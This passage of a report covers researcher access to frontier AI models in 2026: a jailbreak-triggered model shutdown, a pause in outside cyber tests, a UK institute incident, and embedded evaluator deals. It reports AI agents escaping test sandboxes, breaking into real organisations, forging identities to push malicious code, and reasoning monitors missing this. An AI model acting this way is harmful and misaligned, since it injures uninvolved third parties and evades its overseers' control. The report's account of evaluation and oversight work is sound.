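Amazon, one of the world's largest companies, had far more influence than the researchers in the earlier cases. Reid Southen, who lost his Midjourney account after embarrassing the company, had no way to make anyone in power listen, while Jassy could reach the Treasury secretary on the day he raised the problem. Academics could not have protected access to Fable by withholding their findings, because the report that led to its shutdown came from Amazon.

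Disclosure rules did little to slow events. Amazon told Anthropic promptly, but the government knew about the jailbreak within two days of Fable's launch and acted the next day, long before the usual 90-day disclosure period had passed. A safe harbor would not have kept Fable available either.

Anthropic's attitude toward researchers made no difference either. The company had invited outsiders to attack Fable, and it publicly opposed the order, but even a researcher with a signed agreement and excellent relations with Anthropic lost access along with everyone else. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground", but a court case would probably have taken far longer than the shutdown.

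In late June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the administration's request and delayed the public release, so independent researchers had to wait for that model too.

### Whether the episode discourages reporting

Someone who finds a jailbreak in a frontier model has a new reason to hesitate before reporting it. Before June 2026, a private report would probably have led the developer to fix the flaw. Now it could also lead the government to shut the model down, taking it away from colleagues who use it for defense. Telling only the developer doesn't remove this risk, because Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks.

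Developers also have reason to hesitate. An unnamed legal expert asked Bloomberg Government why a company would volunteer for government testing if it believed the tests were inaccurate and could still lead to such drastic action. A developer that invites fewer outsiders to attack its models will receive fewer reports that could embarrass it. Anthropic instead promised more testing, but at the time the government controlled whether it could sell its best models.

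There is little evidence that researchers have become more reluctant to report flaws. Stamos, Moussouris and the legal expert were predicting what would happen, and they mostly feared that developers would weaken their models, not that researchers would stop reporting flaws. No published count or survey seems to show a fall in jailbreak reports. Fable's own numbers can't show whether reports fell, because the model had been public for only three days before the shutdown and its HackerOne program opened afterward. A better test would compare reports about other companies' models before and after June 12.

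0DIN, a program that pays people for reporting flaws in AI systems, was not deterred. It said it already had 11 jailbreaks when Amazon's made headlines, and it promised to test Fable again as soon as the model came back. But 0DIN's business depends on such reports and its researchers get paid for them, while an academic who relies on the same model for her own work has more to lose.

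## Outside cyber tests paused after models reached real systems

In July 2026, about six weeks after Fable's shutdown, Anthropic paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking ability because of a mistake at Irregular, a testing company. Irregular had left a test environment connected to the internet, and Claude models had used the connection to break into real organizations. Testers who had made no such mistake also had to stop, and by the end of August they could resume only under stricter rules. In September, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had reported an accident of its own, missed the early tests of a new Anthropic model. The evidence points to US government policy as the main reason for AISI's absence.

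### How outsiders test a model's hacking ability

Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises. Testers invent a company, hide a piece of secret information (the flag) on one of its machines, and tell the model to break in and retrieve it by any method. A larger version, the cyber range, simulates a whole network. Anthropic uses the results to design safeguards before it releases a model. It works with outside partners because they provide an independent assessment and more varied scenarios than it could build alone, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

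Cyber tests are usually run with the developer's filters against hacking switched off, because otherwise they would mostly measure the filters. In hacking tests of Fable 5.1, the filters sent requests to the older Opus 4.8 so consistently that Fable did about as well as Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Mythos 5.1, the same model tested without filters, wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts in a test based on flaws in an old version of Firefox. A criminal who got around Fable's filters would have the same abilities as Mythos.

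Without filters, the test environment is almost the only barrier between the model and the outside world. The tester has also told the model to attack something and may repeat the exercise thousands of times, so even rare misbehavior will probably turn up. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened in July.

### What Anthropic found in July

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. By July 24 it had found six runs in which Claude had broken into real systems at a total of three organizations, and it published an account on July 30. In all six, Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup.

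Claude used simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, and much of the time it treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In the worst case, it got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. The two organizations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. OpenAI and Meta also named Irregular as the source of incidents with their models, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*.

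In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. In a later assessment, after more analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It still believed that none of the four incidents would have happened in a properly sealed environment, so fixing the environments first made sense.

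### The pause and the new conditions

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious runs. It paused internal tests of unreleased models only briefly, but the pause in outside tests seems to have been longer. Both were running again by August 31, when Anthropic described its changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The document doesn't give the date outside tests resumed, but their pause lasted at most 39 days.

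Anthropic openly attributed the pause to the incidents, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports the same cause. That makes this one of the clearer cases of an accident leading to a loss of access.

Anthropic now asks every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It follows them in its own tests too. They don't apply to customers who use an ordinary product such as Fable 5. Each one addresses something that went wrong that summer:

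| Condition | What the tester has to do | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed sandbox | Block every connection except the one to the model's API, keep the API keys outside, and verify this before each evaluation | Irregular's machines could reach the internet without either company knowing |
| Search for escape routes | Have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision | OpenAI's models had escaped through an unknown flaw |
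| Solvable task | Confirm that the challenge has a solution | One Claude model couldn't reach its fictional target and scanned about 9,000 real ones |
| Stated scope | List the targets, permitted actions and network limits in every prompt | Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where Claude could look |
| Live monitoring | Watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that leaves the scope | Anthropic had mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterward |
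| Internet access by exception | Work out with Anthropic whether the tester can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves the scope | AISI had deliberately given models internet access without monitoring built for the test |

Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the model finds an open connection, but the statement of fact becomes false, and the model may conclude that the internet it has reached is fake. Anthropic thinks this may have happened in July.

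The restriction on internet access is the most likely to make the tests less informative. Real attackers can download tools and look up weaknesses online. A model that fails in a sealed sandbox might succeed with a search engine, so the tester could underestimate it. Anthropic allows for exceptions, but its staff help decide whether an outsider's test qualifies.

### Who can afford to comply

Writing a clearer prompt takes almost no effort, and any competent tester should already check that a challenge has a solution. Searching for escape routes and monitoring live runs take much more work. Anthropic recommends probing the sandbox at length before an evaluation, ideally inside a second sandbox. In the four incidents, Claude worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run, so a tester also needs someone to respond to alerts at night.

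In AISI's results from later in the year, the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network used 73 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, Anthropic's usual $1,000 research grant would pay for five runs. A hundred runs would cost $16,800, not including a second model to monitor the first. Developers may let their chosen testers use the models for free, but the testers still have to build and maintain the rest of the testing setup.

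A cheap monitor may also fail. Anthropic tried its own monitors on the incidents, and those designed to block actions during a run reliably caught the behavior. But monitors that read a model's reasoning afterward missed the Mythos 5 incident because they classified the targets as simulated based on that reasoning. A small group could easily build a monitor with the same weakness, and Anthropic doesn't mention offering outsiders the monitor it built for itself. Testers also depend on the company for access to the reasoning they are supposed to monitor.

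A government institute with a security team can meet these conditions, but a small academic team probably can't unless it borrows someone else's sandbox. It could still design a benchmark and let the developer run it. Anthropic, for example, ran ExploitBench, a benchmark built by outside researchers, to test how far Mythos 5.1 could get in exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine.

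Having the developer run a benchmark is much cheaper for outsiders, but the developer then controls how the test runs. For ExploitGym, another benchmark in the system card, each model judged whether its own successful exploits had used the intended flaw. The benchmark's designers had checked this kind of judging against expert reviews, but an outside evaluator might prefer a different judge.

### Whether evaluators lost or gave up work

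Irregular cut off internet access for every model it evaluates and doesn't plan to restore it until the company has a new way to contain the models, according to a source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). A spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Irregular had resolved the problems and was developing new standards for safe testing.

No evaluator seems to have said publicly that it lost a contract, abandoned a study or stopped testing frontier models because of the pause or the new conditions, but this is weak evidence that none did. Confidentiality agreements may keep some quiet, as with Sora's testers, and an evaluator that wants to see the next model has little reason to complain about the terms. A university group that never applied because of the cost would also go uncounted.

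Other testers had to accept stricter rules partly because of Irregular's mistake, but they learned little from its public account. The company didn't say how many incidents there were. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Irregular promised a paper on how to run evaluations securely but gave no date.

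### A justified pause with an uneven cost

Anthropic had strong reasons to stop everyone at first. It had just learned that models without filters had attacked real companies for months without anyone noticing. It didn't know how many other test environments had the same fault, and its discovery of the fourth incident in August showed that its first search had been incomplete. Another Claude incident could have harmed people who had nothing to do with AI testing and had never agreed to the risk. OpenAI had much less at stake when it locked out all the Sora artists after some leaked access.

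Anthropic had less reason to keep out testers who could prove that their sandboxes were sealed. It could have inspected and readmitted testers one at a time, and it may have done so, but it gives no details of how outside testing resumed. Anthropic restarted its own tests after only a brief pause, although its prompts and patchy monitoring had contributed to the incidents. So for part of the summer, Anthropic could probably measure the hacking ability of its unreleased models while independent testers could not.

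The timing made this worse, because Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, the day after it announced that outside tests had resumed. If a tester regained access only in the last week of August, it had a few days before the launch to examine the strongest hacking model Anthropic had released. According to the system card, METR looked at the model's ability to speed up AI research, and another outside partner saw it exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside its environment, which Anthropic rated a minor incident. But the main cyber scores came from Anthropic's internal tests. The pause may not be the reason, because Anthropic runs most of its evaluations itself.

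### The UK institute's accident and its loss of access

AISI had its own accident in the same week as Anthropic's search. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. It deliberately gave them internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

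In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to vouch for it. The project's maintainer rejected the code. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its first alert and found no evidence of real-world harm. This happened between July 25 and 28, so Anthropic's halt on July 23 had not stopped the test, perhaps because Mythos 5 was already available to selected customers.

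In its August 4 report, AISI promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and extra checks that models could solve each task in the intended way. Four weeks later, Anthropic asked all its testers for much the same measures.

Anthropic then launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it beforehand, although it had given access to similar US bodies. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests.

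In 2025, Anthropic had given AISI and its US counterpart unusually deep access, including versions of its models with no safeguards, early versions of its filters, and the scores those filters assigned to each request. Government testers used this access to develop a universal jailbreak, which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, according to the company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). AISI could look for such weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 only after the launch, if at all.

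On September 22, Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. ITPro took the request to mean that AISI would not get the models launched that week. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

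### Whether the August incident played a part

Anthropic withheld the next Mythos model from AISI four weeks after the institute reported that Mythos 5 had attacked real people during its test, and the timing invites suspicion that the two events are connected. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, set them side by side and pointed out that AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 even though it, too, had been restricted to selected US organizations. That restriction alone therefore doesn't explain the change. Anthropic didn't give AISI an explanation, according to Bloomberg, so it may have had an undisclosed concern about the institute's security. AISI might also not have finished putting the new conditions in place by September 1.

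But nothing public connects the accident to the loss of access, and several facts suggest a different cause. Anthropic told AISI that no organization outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic had been worried only about AISI's sandbox, it would have had no reason to exclude every other foreign organization. Its launch announcement said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the United States and other countries.

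A senior US official also gave Politico a reason unrelated to AISI's conduct: "Because they're American companies". Stan reports that the aim was to secure US systems before foreign partners saw the models. The White House made the same request of OpenAI, whose model accounted for only two of the 19 actions. OpenAI had not cut AISI off on its own initiative, and the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in early September, a month after AISI published its incident report.

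The most likely explanation is that the US government wanted to examine new models first, as the June order on foreign access to Fable and Mythos had suggested. The evidence is stronger for the models launched in late September than for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before Politico reported the White House's request. The August accident may have made Britain's case harder to argue in Washington, but no official or company has said so.

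### Access returns in October

On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request and that developers could again give AISI early access to their models (via The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. It isn't clear whether AISI was also testing Mythos 5.1.

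Diplomacy seems to have restored access. Narayan had lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Neither he nor the newspapers mentioned new security measures at AISI as a condition, which is further evidence that the August accident was not the main obstacle.

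Narayan wouldn't promise that the arrangement would last. He told Bloomberg that a country that relies on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Events in September showed that a company's goodwill may not be enough if its own government objects. AISI isn't asking for the power to compel access. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on the day of Narayan's announcement, says that AISI does not seek to impose requirements on developers and wants to work out good practice with them.

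By December, AISI was again publishing tests of OpenAI's models with their safeguards switched off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both took control of the sensitive part of a simulated company network in every run they completed. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network and planned to use it to test other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

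Even so, AISI had made a mistake in the setup. Help Net Security reports that a misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections and reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. This time, the machines they reached were part of the simulation.

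## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. After a summer of bad publicity, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access an employee has. By mid-November, the two companies had named six organizations for their new evaluation programs. These six gained new access after an accident that might have led a developer to shut outsiders out, but most researchers gained none.

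### Six days at OpenAI

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the breach on site. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, but the investigation grew to six days over three visits, according to Reuters. The researchers got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data, so stopping after two days would have meant writing their report from an incomplete record.

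Even six days was short for the amount of material. The team gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it wrote in its report, quoted by Mother Jones, have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they admitted that they worried developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This is direct evidence that dependence on goodwill can change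 what evaluators publish, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

Embedded work had begun before the breach. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes a March 2026 account of a staff member who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to do similar work at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, on stricter terms than Anthropic or OpenAI now offers METR or Apollo Research. The researchers had escorts and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

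### The September pledges

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. He proposed embedded evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day to give outsiders employee-level access too, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

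In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues that evaluators need to work on site. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the developer's staff are using it, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can check those through an API. Apollo was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but a tester who gets a finished model for a week can't examine how the company trained it.

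More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter that month setting out minimum conditions for evaluators. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. In late September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Independent evaluation was one of its four safety measures, but the accord did not specify how evaluators should work.

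The breach was probably not the only reason for the pledges. Amodei was responding to growing concerns about runaway AI, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. When OpenAI later signed agreements with evaluators, it said the agreements also supported its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* treats this as an admission that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act, which goes further than what OpenAI said.

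### The dispute over who controls publication

As late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

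The companies had some reason to worry about leaks, since an organization that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

Anthropic told Reuters that the account of strict control didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with had control over their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

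Both replies leave room for substantial control. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve newcomers' reports, and OpenAI kept the power to redact, which can remove most of what makes a finding useful. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a monitor misses 40% of an agent's attempts to hide its actions because the monitor never reads one type of log. OpenAI might treat both the percentage and the type of log as confidential. Readers would then learn only that the monitor has weaknesses, which is true of every monitor.

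This can happen even when a developer acts in good faith, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that control over access still gives the companies leverage. She said evaluators with privileged access "know that it comes at a cost".

### METR's place at Anthropic

On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day, and Reuters reported the terms.

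Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what Anthropic withheld. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

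METR's right to object to redactions gives Anthropic a reason to make few of them, since a public complaint from an evaluator it chose would be embarrassing. But readers can't judge whether such a complaint is right, because they can't see the redacted passage.

Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Evaluators in the top tier have similar publication rights and also get employee-like access.

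SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier. It has published a trial review of one Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the next report, from August. After that review, Anthropic may give SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. Because Anthropic must approve the review and will then decide whether to move SecureBio to a higher tier, even an honest reviewer might hesitate to include harsh criticism.

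In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, before the two companies had worked out what Faculty could see or how it would report. Faculty is due to evaluate models, run adversarial tests and check whether models behave as intended. In October, Anthropic said its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. It was also in talks with Hugging Face.

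Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He said large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that METR's staff would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, but he still preferred the arrangement to none. Six people can do useful work if they are free to concentrate on the most dangerous activities. The bank comparison is also weak because bank examiners have legal authority to be there, whereas METR depends on Anthropic's agreement.

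### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It said assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training. The terms differ considerably among the four organizations.

Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims:

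- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behavior.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo plans two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

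OpenAI decides in advance which employees Apollo can interview. If any other employee approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. These rules guard against publishing an offhand remark that turns out to be wrong. They also prevent employees from telling Apollo in confidence about problems management would rather hide. METR's proposal for private interviews would have avoided this.

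METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment will cover OpenAI's monitoring if METR and OpenAI agree on its scope.

Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would see more models and learn how test results affect decisions to release them.

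Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyze what happens inside models as OpenAI trains them. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but helping a developer debug its models is different from independently checking that developer.

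The table compares the main terms of the agreements at both companies.

| Evaluator | Subject | Team or length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Six people | Close to that of internal risk teams | No veto over findings; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | One review | Narrow | Needs approval |
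| Faculty at Anthropic | Evaluations, adversarial tests and model behavior | Early stage | Less than METR's | Fewer rights than METR |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in one training run | Unclear | Saved models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Unclear |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Covert subversion and its detection | Six people, four months | Selected models, data, monitoring systems and staff | Two reports; Apollo can explain the effect of redactions |
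| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Selected models, tests, documents and staff | No results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Unclear | "Deep access", not defined further | Some findings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

### Measured against Altman's pledge

OpenAI's critics said these terms fell well short of employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She said only two of the four seemed to have real permission to talk to employees. HeadTopics also carries NPR's story, under the title *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

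Mother Jones objected that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluator's team. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but OpenAI's announcement supports part of the criticism. The company acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted to survey misalignment broadly and analyze internal incidents such as the Hugging Face breach. For experiments on unreleased models, METR thought evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

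Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that in his last week there he saw outside evaluators negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had recently fired Balesni and two other researchers who were closely involved with the Hugging Face report. The stated reason was apparently that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Mowshowitz takes no position on whether OpenAI was right, but thinks the firings could make the remaining staff more cautious with evaluators.

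OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen to test its most important safety claims. The company also said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

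The critics are right about the pledge. None of the evaluators at OpenAI has terms as broad as METR's at Anthropic, and none is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. But Apollo can discuss the effect of redactions, which METR and Redwood could not do independently in their summer pilot. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will have about 500 working days between them, compared with 18 for the three Hugging Face investigators.

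### What METR has published about Anthropic since

On November 5, METR published two reports on Anthropic. They came from a separate review that began before the embedded arrangement, but they give some idea of how much a well-connected evaluator can tell the public. Between mid-August and late October, Anthropic supplied internal data for one of the reports, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR also interviewed employees.

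METR, a nonprofit, concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, the estimated rate on one set of benchmarks was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

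METR could also disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July 15 models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed already to have been crossed (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

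METR had much less freedom to show its evidence. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might therefore reach a different conclusion from the same material, but the public can't have one review it.

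Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, but it also suited Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public.

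For this review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Its newer agreement with METR is supposed to limit redactions to narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. Most explanations of why research is speeding up would fall outside those three examples. If the embedded team reports on the same subject and Anthropic still removes most of the evidence, the new limits will have made little difference.

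### Chosen, shown and invited back

Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, decide what to show them and can decline to renew an agreement. METR takes no payment from them for its evaluations, although developers give it model access and tokens, according to METR's *Featured Research*. In August, METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. The companies therefore can't threaten its budget as they might a contractor's, but they can end the access that makes its reports valuable.

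METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it moderated what it wrote, trying not to invite "salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety", though it stood by its conclusions. But customers and lawmakers would often want such comparisons, and METR is one of very few organizations that have seen enough of several developers to make them.

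Public agreements make it harder for a developer to withdraw quietly. If Anthropic sent METR's six employees home, journalists would ask why. By contrast, when a company drops log-probabilities from an API, many customers learn about it from an error message. A short pilot gives less protection than an open-ended arrangement. OpenAI can let Transluce's six-week pilot expire without canceling anything, and the follow-up planned for 2027 is only an intention.

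### Access for a few and access for the many

Embedded evaluators can answer questions that ordinary researchers can't. For example, the evidence that Anthropic is speeding up depends partly on models the company has never released. API access, however extensive, would not have let a university group discover the speedup or check how OpenAI monitors its agents.

But embedded evaluators can't replace hundreds of independent groups. They work on a handful of subjects agreed with the developer, and a researcher who studies bias or memorization still needs log-probabilities, fine-tuning or stable old models. Academics can also repeat one another's experiments when they have the same access. If METR makes a mistake with data that only METR and Anthropic can see, hardly anyone could notice it.

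So far there is no good evidence that developers are closing public access because they now have evaluators inside. OpenAI began winding down its fine-tuning service in May, four months before Altman's pledge, and access to log-probabilities had been disappearing for longer. The risk is that developers will cite their embedded evaluators when refusing future requests for such features, and that this will make the refusals look more reasonable.

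The two kinds of access could support each other instead. Researchers outside OpenAI and Google see only summaries of the models' reasoning and can't check their accuracy. An embedded evaluator could compare a few thousand summaries with the originals and publish how often the summaries leave out something important. The developer would not have to reveal any of the hidden text, and anyone studying the summaries would know how far to trust them.

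## Restraint by researchers and access by right

METR and Redwood chose their words about the Hugging Face breach partly because they worried that developers would stop inviting outside researchers in. Other researchers face a similar choice whenever a finding might lead a developer to remove a feature their colleagues also use. They can hold back to keep developers willing to give access, or press for access that a developer can't withdraw at will.

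### What restraint could mean

Carlini's team asked OpenAI for permission before testing, which made sense because the team was about to copy the company's weights. But if every researcher had to ask, developers would decide which questions outsiders may investigate. Midjourney, for example, would probably not have invited Reid Southen to check whether it copied film stills.

Coordinated disclosure requires less of the researcher, who can publish after a fixed period, usually 90 days, whether or not the company has fixed the flaw. Without a deadline, the developer could delay publication by investigating indefinitely, so the deadline leaves the decision to publish with the researcher. The waiting period also gives the developer time to design a narrow fix, though the developer may remove the whole feature instead.

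She could also publish a finding but withhold the details an attacker would need. The developer already knows those details, so it still has reason to act, but it can take more care if few people can copy the attack. However, other researchers can't check her result.

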